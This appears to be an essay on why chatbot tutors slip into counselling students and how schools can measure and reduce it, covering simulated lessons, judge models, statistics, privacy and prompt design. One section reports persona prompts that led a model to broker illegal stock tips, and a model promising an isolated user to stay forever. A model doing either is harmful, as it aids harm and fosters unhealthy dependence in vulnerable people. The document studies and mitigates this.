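One of the successful lessons may show the effect. Its prompt told ChatGPT to call the user Cansu, and ChatGPT did so in each of its first ten replies but in none of the last six. At about the same point, after moving between algorithms, fake news and body image, it began to discuss only algorithms and did so until the end. By then the conversation was well over 1,500 words long. But the appendix doesn't show that any text was missing, and ChatGPT may have stopped using the name for another reason.

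The instructions may have been gone by then, but ChatGPT kept explaining how algorithms work and asking about them, even though the previous topic, body image, could easily have led to the user's feelings. The calculation would predict this after ten replies of teaching. Losing the instructions may do more harm in a conversation that has already turned personal, because the remaining text would then make counselling replies more likely.

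### Early guesses that stick

A chatbot may also keep up a counselling tone because it relies too much on its own earlier replies. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found this over-reliance in a very different setting in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, summarising documents and solving arithmetic problems into pieces. The first piece of one arithmetic problem is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60 and two melt every 15 minutes.

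A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The team ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, comparing this gradual approach with giving complete instructions at the start. Average performance was 39 percent lower when the information arrived gradually, though the paper's introduction describes the drop as a fall from 90 to 65 percent. When the models received all the pieces at once as a list, they performed about 95 percent as well as with the complete instructions, so the rewording explained little of the loss.

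The models could often still do the tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and used the 90th percentile of the scores to measure a model's best work, which fell by only 16 percent. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, their measure of unreliability, grew by 112 percent, so a model's score depended a lot on how a particular conversation went.

The models tended to offer a full solution before they had all the facts. They made assumptions about the rest, then built on the faulty answer when the missing facts arrived. Chance differences in early replies could therefore have large effects later. When GPT-4o received complete instructions, lowering its randomness from the usual setting to the minimum cut the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8. In the gradual conversations, the gap was still about 30 points with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at the minimum.

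On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the instructions all at once and 59.1 when it received them gradually. When every message repeated everything the user had revealed so far, the score rose only to 65.3. Losing track of the facts therefore explains only part of the drop. The model's earlier attempts were still in the conversation, which may be why Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation and put everything they have said into the first message.

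Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the main cause is a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than a lack of ability, and report that a method based on this view significantly reduced the loss. For a tutor, the two explanations are fairly compatible. A chatbot could misread a vague request for interaction as an invitation to discuss the learner's life, then build on that reading because nobody corrects it.

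Applying these findings to a counselling tone is an inference, because Laban and colleagues tested tasks with answers they could score and measured neither tone nor role. Their models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also no longer the newest. In one exception to their findings, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lost little performance when they translated a document a few sentences at a time, since they could handle each part almost separately. A series of fraction exercises resembles that task more than a discussion of loneliness does, so a tutor might recover from a stray personal question more easily when teaching mathematics.

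### Emotional conversations and the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied conversations much closer to counselling. They examined activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. This required access to the models' internals, so they used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The team had each model play 275 roles, including tutor, counsellor and ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which made 1,200 answers. A judge model removed those that weren't in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest. They did the same for answers the model gave as its usual self, then subtracted:

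Assistant Axis = average for the usual assistant − average across the roles

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. A reply's position along this direction is a single number, high when the activations resemble those of the usual assistant and low when they resemble those of the other characters. To check that the direction affected behaviour, the researchers pushed activations toward the low end. Qwen then tended to present itself as a person, and one answer gave its birthplace as São Paulo.

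The next experiment measured how the position changed during conversations. Other language models played the users, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations, where the user was working through emotional problems, and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same whichever of three language models played the user.

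The learner's latest message seems to matter a great deal. Lu and colleagues tried to predict the position of each reply from the meaning of the message just before it. The message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position.

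If tutors behave similarly, a counselling tone would persist mainly because the learner keeps confiding, and a question about the subject could end it. In one of the case studies, Qwen began a conversation as a broker of illegal stock-market information, but its position returned to the normal range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. There would still be feedback, because what a learner writes depends on what the chatbot has just asked, but much of it seems to pass through the learner.

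The researchers also tried to prevent the movement with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum position, τ, and changes the activations only when they fall below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the direction of the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ for the position along it. If the position is below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise the last term is zero and nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the usual assistant's average position and applied the formula at 8 neighbouring layers out of 64 in Qwen and 16 out of 80 in Llama.

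In those two models, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent when prompts told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. It didn't lower performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, though four tests can miss other side effects. Capping requires control over the model's activations, which a teacher who uses a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

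Capping might not stop a tutor from counselling, however. In one case study, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and became increasingly isolated. Without the cap, Qwen promised to stay with the user forever. With it, Qwen still gave emotional support but encouraged contact with other people. The second reply is much safer, but a tutor who gave it during a lesson on fractions would still be counselling the student.

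The axis may not separate tutors from counsellors. When the team pushed two models without instruction tuning toward the assistant's end, the models more often described their jobs in ways that resembled the work of therapists and consultants. The usual assistant therefore seems to share some traits with a therapist already, so a tutor could start counselling without moving far along the axis. A tutor that did move far might be turning into something else, such as a devoted companion. The study didn't test either possibility, and it used simulated users and none of the most capable models.

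### Which explanation fits the transcript?

In the therapist transcript, ChatGPT began asking personal questions in its first reply. No earlier exchange could have weakened the instructions by then, and the conversation was far too short for the software to have cut them. Fading or truncated instructions could at most explain why the questions continued.

Even in that conversation, fading instructions don't explain the tone well. The user's only instruction about the form of the conversation was to include them by asking questions, and ChatGPT was still doing so in its last reply. It had no instruction about how to teach that could have faded. A tutor with a detailed prompt would be a better test, because it would have more instructions that could fade.

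The feedback explanation fits the later replies well. When the user mentioned loneliness, ChatGPT asked about anxiety and low self-esteem. When the user admitted to being tired of keeping up appearances, ChatGPT turned to how they would feel after a break. The second reply is harder to explain this way, because the user had just said that nothing bad had ever happened to them, and ChatGPT still asked about changes in their friends' mood. Its own first questions may have been enough to keep it asking questions like these. The request and the subject were also still in the text, and could have produced the second set of questions as they had the first.

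The conversation with the prompt "like a teacher" shows that the feedback can fail. The user's remark about feeling like a loser was about as strong a cue for counselling as anything in the therapist transcript, yet ChatGPT soon moved on to privacy. Its established pattern of explaining a point and then asking about it may have influenced its replies more than the confession did. With only one conversation of each kind, chance could also account for the difference.

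Researchers could separate these influences by editing the therapist transcript and having a chatbot write the next reply to each version many times. One version would replace ChatGPT's early personal questions with questions about social media, another would replace the learner's confiding answers with neutral ones, and a third would make both changes. If the neutral answers alone stopped the counselling, the learner's messages would be the main reason it persists. If it stopped only when both were changed, ChatGPT's earlier replies would matter too. If it continued in all three versions, the original request and its subject would be the likely cause.

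## How can the behaviour be measured?

A school choosing a tutor first needs to know how often the tutor counsels students, though editing the therapist transcript could help explain why the counselling continues. A school or developer could measure how often it happens by running a few hundred simulated lessons, labelling them with a judge model and having people check the labels. If the behaviour is rare, these checks are very important, because even a good judge model can then label more false cases than real ones.

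### A test with 600 lessons

The tester should use the product, model and settings that students will use, and start every lesson in a fresh conversation with memory switched off. Otherwise, a feeling that one simulated learner mentioned could come up in the next learner's lesson. The lessons vary in four ways.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Request | "Make it interactive by asking me questions"; "Ask me short questions to check what I have learned" |
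| Subject | Adding fractions; how social media algorithms work; the harms of social media |
| System prompt | None; one that describes a tutor and the lesson |
| Simulated learner | One who stays on the subject; one who mentions a feeling once |

Running each of the 24 combinations 25 times gives 600 lessons, with 200 on each subject and 300 for each version of the other features.

The 25 runs needn't all use the same wording. Koyuturk and colleagues planned to test paraphrased prompts. A tester could similarly write each request in five ways and run each version five times, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd phrase.

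The system prompt should not mention feelings or personal questions. If it banned them, the test would measure how well the chatbot obeys a ban, which is worth measuring separately.

Each lesson should last for ten of the chatbot's replies, because the therapist transcript became most like counselling only near its end.

Both learners can be language models that follow strict rules. They write short messages and answer questions about the subject, sometimes wrongly. If the tutor asks something personal, they give a brief answer such as "a bit" and add nothing. In the fourth message, the second learner also writes, "I keep getting this wrong and I feel stupid", and then goes back to the subject. The wording of this remark is fixed so that every tutor has the same opportunity to reply like a therapist.

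The remark shouldn't suggest danger, because a tutor should then interrupt the lesson. Such conversations need their own test with other criteria.

### What to count

Suppose a tutor is teaching fractions to the learner who stays on the subject. In its fourth reply, it gives a hint and then asks whether mathematics makes the learner anxious. The learner answers "a bit", and the fifth and sixth replies are entirely about anxiety. The seventh returns to the sum, and the lesson continues normally until the tenth.

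| Measure | How to calculate it | In this lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsolicited personal question | Conversations with at least one, divided by all conversations | Counts as one |
| Counselling replies | Counselling replies divided by all the chatbot's replies | 2 of 10 |
| Start of drift | Number of the first reply that abandons teaching for another role without a request | 5 |
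| Time until the lesson resumes | Replies from the start of drift until the next teaching reply | 2 |

The tutor asks about anxiety in its fourth reply but is still teaching at that point, so drift starts with the fifth. Another tester might count from the question instead. Either rule works if the tester applies it to every lesson and states it with the results.

An average would be misleading for the last two measures. A lesson without drift has no starting turn, and entering zero or ten for it would distort the average. A clearer measure is the share of lessons that had drifted by each reply, for example 1 percent by the third and 3 percent by the tenth. Also, if a tutor is still counselling in its tenth reply, the tester knows only the minimum time until the lesson would have resumed.

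The first two measures are both necessary, because a tutor can also comfort learners without asking them anything personal.

Results should also be reported separately for learners who mention a feeling and those who don't. Half of the learners in this test mention one, but the proportion in a real class will be different, so a single percentage for all 600 lessons wouldn't predict how often students will encounter the behaviour.

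### Instruments that measure something close

Several existing instruments could supply parts of such a test. None of them measures this behaviour directly.

The response error rate from 2023 counts replies that are "incorrect", "irrelevant" or "inappropriate", so it can miss counselling replies. If a user says they feel lonely, a sympathetic reply is relevant, and most people would find it appropriate. Koyuturk and colleagues separated a reply's consistency with the prompt from its consistency with the user's messages, and reported no conflict between the two in their tests. Still, one would expect a conflict in counselling, because sympathy can suit the user's last message but not the teacher's instructions.

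The denominator, the total number of utterances, is also ambiguous. The therapist transcript has seven messages from each side. If two of ChatGPT's replies were errors, the error rate would be 29 percent counting only its replies, but 14 percent counting all messages.

Google has measured how often its tutor pretends to share sensitive information about itself. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) describe the tutor, LearnLM-Tutor, in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*. It is a version of Gemini 1.0 with further training for tutoring. The team feared that such disclosures could create an inappropriately close relationship or encourage learners to share sensitive information too. A judge model checked for them in five versions of the tutor, and the rates were 6, 4, 0, 1 and 0 percent. The check does not measure whether the tutor asks learners personal questions.

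The team chose the test messages to provoke failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary lessons either. The team also used the judge on conversations from its user studies, to check whether the tutor responded appropriately when learners disclosed something sensitive. These checks are closer to the present problem, because such a disclosure is an obvious point at which a tutor might start counselling.

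Another of Google's checks suggests a way to make the judge's task easier. Training on lessons had made the tutor so encouraging that it sometimes praised harmful questions before declining to answer them. Jurenka and colleagues measured this by giving it only harmful questions, so the judge had to detect praise but didn't have to decide whether it was deserved. The rate of praise fell from 73 percent in the first version to 2 percent in the fifth. The fractions lessons in the proposed test would simplify judging in a similar way. Apart from an intake question or two, teaching someone to add fractions hardly ever requires asking about their life, so the judge can look for any such question and leave the few doubtful ones to people.

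Google's team also used software to search for failures. It turned the tutor's replies into new questions from the learner, generated several responses at each step and kept those that broke a given rule most seriously. This method can uncover failures that take several turns to develop, but it can't show how common they are because it keeps only the worst responses.

### Therapy techniques and human-like behaviour

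A measure of counselling replies could start from the techniques therapists use. In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built BOLT to study language models instructed to act as therapists. It labels each reply with whichever of 13 techniques appear in it. Six are reflections, which restate something about the client, such as their emotions or strengths. Three are open questions, about experiences, perspectives or emotions. The rest are problem-solving, planning, normalising (acknowledging a feeling and reassuring the client that it is common) and psychoeducation, which includes teaching people how to cope.

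These labels fit the therapist transcript, in which ChatGPT called the user's loneliness common, asked about bad experiences and suggested setting boundaries. But they would also fit a lot of ordinary teaching. Pointing out what a student did well is close to a reflection on strengths, and a lesson on body image may include ways of coping because the teacher asked for them. A tester would need another label for teaching, and should count a reply as counselling only when the counselling techniques replace the teaching.

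BOLT's results are also a reason not to rely on counting questions. When GPT-4 acted as a therapist, it gave problem-solving advice 29 percentage points more often than human therapists did in good sessions, and asked about experiences 21 points less often. If tutors behave similarly, some will slip into counselling by giving advice while asking few personal questions. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and current ones may behave differently.

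The labels themselves need checking. For therapists' replies, BOLT's best method had a precision of 56.0 percent, meaning that on average 56 percent of the labels it gave for a technique were correct. Its recall, the share of true cases it found, was 59.5 percent. Chiu and colleagues summarise the two as an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This measure averaged 57.7 percent across the 13 techniques, compared with 14.1 percent for random labels. For most techniques, the method classified between 75.6 percent (questions about experiences) and 95.3 percent (questions about emotions) of replies correctly. The lower accuracy on questions about experiences is a problem because a tutoring test needs to detect them at least as much as questions about emotions. Newer judge models may well do better, but a tester would have to show that.

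AnthroBench is the closest in structure to the proposed test. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. They checked the chatbots' replies for 14 human-like behaviours, ranging from claims to have a body to empathy and validation. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, and a test of single replies would have missed those appearances. A reply was also more likely to show human-like behaviour if it followed one that did, which is consistent with the idea that a counselling tone sustains itself.

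AnthroBench's conversations are about friendship, life coaching, careers and general planning, not lessons, and the opening messages are meant to bring out human-like replies. Good tutors also show empathy, so a high score wouldn't mean that a tutor had stopped teaching. The tool is public and can take other scenarios, so a developer could add lessons and definitions of the two behaviours.

### Checking the judge model

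Six hundred lessons with ten replies each contain 6,000 replies, which is a lot for people to read. A judge model can check most of them if the tester knows how often the model is wrong.

The *EduWild* researchers checked their judge against people. Two of them independently labelled 45 randomly selected conversations with all 29 failure codes, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71. Kappa shows how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

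κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree, corrected for chance. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. The correction matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose two people read the same 200 lessons and each finds six with an unsolicited personal question, but only three of these are the same lessons. They agree on those three and on 191 lessons without such a question, or 97 percent of the total. But two people who each picked six lessons at random would agree on about 94.2 percent, because they would both leave most lessons unmarked. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.48, which reflects much better than 97 percent that each person confirmed only half of the other's findings.

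After comparing their labels, the researchers settled their disagreements and refined the definitions. They gave the judge the refined definitions and ten other conversations as examples. The judge's kappa against the agreed labels for the 45 conversations was 0.85. That doesn't make it more reliable than a person, since, as the researchers point out, the agreed labels no longer contain the individual disagreements that had lowered the first figure.

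The result is encouraging for judging EduWild's common failures but would be weak evidence that a judge can identify personal questions. It combines 1,305 decisions, one for each code in each conversation, so poor agreement on a rare code could go unnoticed. If 1.5 percent of conversations contained an unsolicited personal question, a random sample of 45 would have about an even chance of containing none. The same conversations helped shape the definitions, which may have made the judge seem more reliable than it is. The researchers recommend a check on a separate sample.

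If the behaviour is rare, the tester should add cases deliberately, for example by inserting personal questions or counselling replies into some clean lessons and mixing these with untouched lessons that people have read. The judge's sensitivity is the share of cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean lessons it doesn't flag. Planted cases may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the mixture should also include any natural cases from a pilot run.

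Specificity should be measured for whole lessons, because even a judge that wrongly flags only 2 percent of clean replies will flag at least one reply in 18 percent of clean ten-reply lessons if its mistakes are independent.

AnthroBench reduces such mistakes by using three judge models from different companies. Each judge labels a message three times, and its most common answer becomes its vote. A behaviour counts if two of the three judges find it. In pilot tests, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that showing the judges only examples of what *not* to flag made their labels more precise, whereas adding positive examples led to more false alarms. Voting helps less when the judges make the same mistake. If all three take "Which part feels hardest?" for a question about emotions, the final label will be wrong too.

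### What a small count can show

Suppose people have confirmed that 3 of the 200 fractions lessons contain an unsolicited personal question. The observed rate is 1.5 percent, but another 200 lessons might contain one case or six. A 95 percent Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of lessons and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

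Here the limits are about 0.5 and 4.3 percent. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give a lower limit below zero, which is impossible for a rate. For a class of 30 students who each have one conversation per lesson, 0.5 percent means one case every six or seven lessons, and 4.3 percent means slightly more than one per lesson. With only three cases, a school can't know which of these to expect.

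The rate can be above zero even if a test finds no cases. If the true rate were 1 percent, a sample of 300 lessons would still contain no cases about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A tester who finds none in the 300 lessons with a system prompt can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit, 1.3 percent, because it allows for error in both directions.

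Comparing how often different requests lead to the behaviour requires many cases. Suppose the vague request leads to nine cases in 300 lessons and the specific request to three in another 300. If the wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in seven. Twenty-five lessons per combination are far too few to compare individual combinations, because with a true rate of 1.5 percent, 25 lessons would contain no cases about two times in three.

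These calculations also treat the lessons as independent. If all three fractions cases came from the same paraphrase of the request, they would be better evidence about that wording than about the tutor's general behaviour, and the interval would understate the real uncertainty.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge adds another source of error. If 1.5 percent of 1,000 lessons contain the behaviour, a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity would, on average, correctly flag about 14 lessons and wrongly flag about 20.

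| | Lessons | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| With an unsolicited personal question | 15 | 13.5 |
| Without one | 985 | 19.7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 33.2 |

The judge flags 3.3 percent of the lessons, more than twice the true rate, and only about 41 percent of its flags are correct. Lessons without the behaviour are so much more common that wrongly flagging 2 percent of them produces more flags than the real cases do.

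If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a standard formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0332 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0132 / 0.88, or 1.5 percent. The formula is exact, but its result depends heavily on the specificity. With the same flagged rate, a specificity of 97 percent gives a true rate of 0.4 percent, and 99 percent gives 2.6 percent. A tester who ran the judge on 100 clean lessons and saw two false alarms couldn't tell which of these specificities was right, because the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.6 to 7 percent. Some values in that range would give a negative true rate.

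For a test of this size, it is safer to have people read every flagged lesson. At the rates in the example, the judge would flag about 20 of the 600 lessons, and readers would confirm about eight. This removes the false alarms, and dividing eight by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 corrects for missed cases, giving an estimate of about nine. Readers should also sample some unflagged lessons in case the judge has missed a whole type of counselling. But with only one missed case expected among the 580 unflagged lessons, finding none in the sample wouldn't be strong evidence that the judge had missed nothing.

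### How realistic are simulated learners?

Even an accurate count of the behaviour in simulated lessons could be wrong for lessons with real students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with mathematics problems. At each point in a chat, a language model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the student had actually written.

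Telling a model to act like a student worked poorly. With simple instructions, GPT-4.1 chose the same kind of action as the real student, such as answering or asking for information, only half the time. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one about 2 percent of the time. Models with such instructions gave too many correct answers, asked for information too often and rarely went off topic. They also wrote too much. Real students averaged about four words per message, compared with nearly eleven for GPT-4.1 even after it had seen an example conversation. Where one student answered "yes", GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

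Small models that the team trained on real chats did better, matching the student's kind of action up to 68 percent of the time. But their messages were too short, with the best model averaging about two words per message.

These differences could bias a test for counselling in either direction. A talkative learner gives the tutor more to sympathise with, but one who seldom makes mistakes gives it fewer reasons to sympathise. The rules for the simulated learners can correct some of these differences by requiring short messages, plausible wrong answers and occasional off-topic remarks.

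The learner who mentions a feeling is harder to justify as a test case. Scarlatos and colleagues did not measure emotion, and their chats contained few signs of it. They noticed, however, that some real students seemed helpless throughout a conversation, while the simulated students were all rather alike. A tutor might show much more sympathy to a helpless student than to one who remarks once about feeling stupid.

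Human-likeness ratings aren't a sufficient check on simulated users, because they don't show whether a real person would have written the same messages in the same situation. This is true even when the ratings are high, as in 290 conversations from AnthroBench, where people gave the simulated users an average of 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots.

Basing simulated lessons on real ones can make them more realistic. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025) takes the problem and the main teaching approach from a real dialogue, then has GPT-4o play a teacher, a student and a "Dean", who monitors quality and decides whose turn it is. A tester could also start from real dialogues but should leave out the Dean, because a supervisor who keeps the lesson on course could prevent the personal questions and therapist-like replies that the tester wants to count.

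BOLT also tests models by cutting a real conversation off after one of the client's messages and having the model write the next reply. For a tutor, this would mean using real students' messages. But the chatbot writes only one reply each time, so the method can't show how long the chatbot would take to return to the lesson.

People can also play the students, though this changes the results too. For *EduWild*, 100 American college students acted as the intended users of ten of the teachers' chatbots for at least three minutes each. The judge found that the chatbot gave too much information at once in 40 percent of these conversations, compared with 27 percent of those with real users. It found a missing introduction in 7 percent of the acted conversations and 33 percent of the real ones. Acting may explain only part of these differences, because the real conversations involved more chatbots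 and the researchers averaged the two sets differently.

A simulated test is therefore more useful for comparing two tutors, or two versions of one, than for predicting how often the behaviour will occur in a classroom. Even a comparison could mislead if one tutor responded unusually well to tidy, cooperative messages. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend thorough trials with real students before an educational tool is widely used.

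### The privacy cost of real conversations

Reading real transcripts would avoid the problem of simulated learners, but it would expose what students have told the tutor. A search for counselling replies is more intrusive than an ordinary quality check because it picks out the conversations in which students are most likely to have disclosed something private.

The EduWild researchers removed personal information, obtained users' consent and let them use anonymous links without accounts. They warn that details of a course or conversation could still identify someone indirectly. The risk is greater within a school, where a teacher may recognise a student from a remark about a football match or a sick brother.

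Showing readers only the chatbot's messages would protect learners' privacy less than it seems to, because counselling replies often repeat what the learner has just said. For example, "It must be hard since your parents separated" reveals the separation by itself. Readers also need the learner's messages to decide whether a question was unsolicited.

A more cautious procedure would start with the simulated test and use real conversations only to check its main results. A judge model could run on the school's own computers and flag possible cases. One or two people who don't teach the students could then read the flagged passages, record the labels and delete the text. Students, and parents where necessary, would have to agree beforehand. Some students with the most private conversations would probably refuse, so the measured rate might be too low.

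The school must also decide in advance what happens if a reader finds a message that suggests abuse or self-harm. Complete anonymity protects students from curious teachers, but it would prevent the school from finding a student who needs help. Someone outside the research, such as the school's child-protection officer, could keep the list that links conversations to names and open it only in an emergency. Students should know about this arrangement before they agree to take part.

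## How can it be reduced in a tutor that people use?

Rewriting the tutor's instructions is the place to start, because a teacher can do it in a few minutes. Companies that build tutors can also collect facts about the learner before the lesson, check replies before learners see them, and train the model. None of the trials described here tested these measures against unsolicited personal questions or counselling replies. The evidence comes from related failures, such as asking several questions at once.

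### Give every question a purpose

Koyuturk and colleagues had the most success with prompts that described the interaction step by step. One prompt gave ChatGPT the role of a teacher with a sense of humour. ChatGPT had to explain one aspect of how social media algorithms work, ask one short question about it, wait for the answer, give feedback and move on to the next aspect. It then had to do the same for fake news and body image.

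Most of these details fixed a problem in an earlier version. Without the humour, ChatGPT had responded coldly to wrong answers. Asking for a "short" question made the questions simpler, and the loop kept the lesson going when the learner's answers weren't much help.

The loop also gave ChatGPT something to return to when an answer became slightly personal. In one lesson, it asked why people should check facts before sharing them, and the learner replied, "because people could make fun of me?" ChatGPT called this a valid concern, explained that the main reason was to stop misinformation from spreading, and moved on to body image without asking whether anyone had made fun of the learner.

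ChatGPT didn't follow the prompt exactly. In both published lessons that used it, ChatGPT moved on from algorithms after a single point, although the prompt told it to cover every aspect first. The paper reports that the prompt worked robustly over multiple conversations but sometimes still produced rigid, essay-like replies, without giving a frequency.

The prompt was also fragile. The working versions told ChatGPT to call the learner "Cansu" or "Dear". When the prompt told it to ask for the learner's name instead, ChatGPT invented the learner's answers or praised answers nobody had given. This happened whether the request came before the role, directly after it, or in a list of rules. In one of these lessons, ChatGPT never asked for the name.

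The name may not have been the cause, because a line break at the end of the working prompt led to the same failure. ChatGPT seems to have been so prone to writing out the whole lesson at once that almost any change could trigger it. This problem has probably become less common. *EduWild* added two failures to its list based on conversations from 2025 and 2026, but none of the 29 on the final list is a chatbot writing the learner's answers.

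The request in the therapist transcript asked ChatGPT to include the user "by asking questions" and left everything else open. A learner could ask for the same lesson like this:

> Teach me about the negative aspects of social media, one point at a time. After each point, ask me one short question that checks whether I understood it, then wait for my answer. Please don't ask about my own life.

A teacher who writes the system prompt can be more thorough:

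> Teach the learner how social media can harm people. Cover three points in this order: people show an edited version of their lives, algorithms favour posts that hold attention, and false stories spread quickly. Explain each point in at most 100 words, with an example about invented people. Then ask one short question that the learner can answer from your explanation. End your message there and wait. When the learner answers, say what is right, correct what is wrong and go on to the next point. Do not ask about the learner's own life, feelings, friends or family. If the learner mentions a feeling, acknowledge it in one sentence and return to the lesson. If the learner mentions abuse, self-harm or danger, stop the lesson and show the school's help message.

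Nobody has tested these wordings. The second paragraph of the teacher's version probably matters most, because it gives the chatbot something else to ask. A ban on personal questions doesn't specify what to ask instead, and chatbots sometimes break explicit bans. The examples about invented people let the tutor discuss envy or loneliness without asking about the learner's own experience.

The 100-word limit exists because chatbots tend to write far more than learners do, and a long reply has more room for a stray question at the end. In the conversations that *EduWild* collected from the intended users, the median chatbot message had 141 words and the median user message had nine.

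A chatbot tutor may not follow even detailed instructions. Among the chatbots with outside users in that study, the median system prompt was 500 words long, yet many of the chatbots still skipped steps. A teacher should test a new prompt many times before giving it to students, including with a learner who mentions a feeling.

### Ask for facts on a form

The learner can enter facts such as their school year, goal and available time on a form before the chat begins, and the software can add them to the system prompt, for example as "The learner is in year 8, has 20 minutes and has not studied fractions since last year." The chatbot then doesn't need to ask for them. Playlab, the platform the *EduWild* teachers used, lets a chatbot's author collect this information before a chat starts.

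A form also keeps these questions from interfering with the lesson. In the 2023 lesson for the eight-year-old girl, ChatGPT asked about like-minded friends in the same message as the required question about her culture. She answered only the question about her culture. ChatGPT then talked about Iran and never returned to the question about friends, which would have led into the idea of an echo chamber.

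A form also solves the name problem. ChatGPT could use a name that was already in the prompt, and a form puts the name there, so the chatbot doesn't have to ask for it, wait for the answer and remember it.

Teachers can check a form in advance, which they can't do with questions a chatbot makes up during a lesson. They can make fields optional and offer lists of answers instead of empty boxes, so that a child choosing a school year isn't given space to explain why they missed a term. The form should contain only what the tutor will use. A question such as "How do you feel about mathematics?" would still be personal if it were on the form.

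A form is less useful than a sample problem for finding out what a learner knows. It also can't stop a chatbot from asking about something that isn't on it, such as whether the learner has ever felt anxious, so the system prompt still needs to deal with those questions. *EduWild* didn't compare chatbots with and without forms, so it is unknown how much a form helps.

### Instructions that accompany every reply

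*EduWild* provides the best experimental evidence on instructions. It introduces a "harness", a set of additional instructions and stored notes that works with any teacher's chatbot without changing the teacher's prompt.

Before the first conversation, the model reads the teacher's prompt and lists everything the learner has to do. If the prompt says that students must describe a painting before the tutor names its style, the list includes that requirement and the exact words that support it. The software checks that the quotation appears in the prompt, then stores the list for later conversations. The list covers only the learner's tasks, so it wouldn't include a rule against the tutor asking certain questions.

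The chatbot then writes a short welcome that states its role and scope, and asks an opening question if the teacher required one. For each later reply, the model receives the teacher's prompt, the stored list, the whole conversation and six further instructions, which the researchers call controls.

They tested the harness on the ten chatbots with the most conversations from outside users. They randomly assigned 100 American college students to one of the original chatbots and 100 to a version with the harness, and asked them to act as the chatbot's intended user. The table shows the share of conversations in which a judge model found each failure.

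| What the control requires | Failure it targets | Original | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the teacher's steps and build on what the learner has done | Missing steps | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Keep the amount of information manageable | Too much information | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Ask the learner for one thing at a time | Several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Respect what the teacher permits and forbids | Broken prohibitions | 12.1% | 5.0% |
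| Claim only what the available information supports | Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| State the tutor's role once, at the start | No introduction | 6.9% | 0.9% |

Conversations with the original chatbots contained an average of 1.406 of these six failures, compared with 0.489 for conversations with the harness. This is a large improvement for something that needs no training, although missing steps remained common. The researchers didn't test the parts of the harness separately, so the trial can't show whether the welcome, the stored list or the controls contributed most to the improvement.

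They didn't measure personal questions either, but two of the controls are closely related. The control on questions discourages "repeating an optional intake request" that the tutor doesn't need for the current question. Under the control on steps, the tutor shouldn't make a learner supply a name or title before it answers a relevant question. Both would help with a tutor that keeps asking about a learner's school year, but neither mentions feelings.

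Limiting the tutor to one request per reply should make personal questions rarer because the tutor would ask fewer questions overall. In the therapist transcript, ChatGPT asked 14 questions in seven replies. With the limit, it could have asked at most seven. But the limit doesn't determine which question the tutor keeps. In its third reply, ChatGPT asked whether social media can contribute to anxiety and whether the user had ever felt it. If it had kept only the second question, the conversation would have become more personal.

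The harness also makes a chatbot follow the teacher's wishes more closely, whatever they are. It instructs the chatbot not to add prohibitions of its own, so a teacher who doesn't want personal questions still has to say so. If a teacher's prompt requires students to begin by sharing how they feel, the harness stores that as a requirement. A developer could add a seventh control that allows questions about the student's life only when the teacher has requested them or the next teaching step depends on the answer. This control would need to be tested separately.

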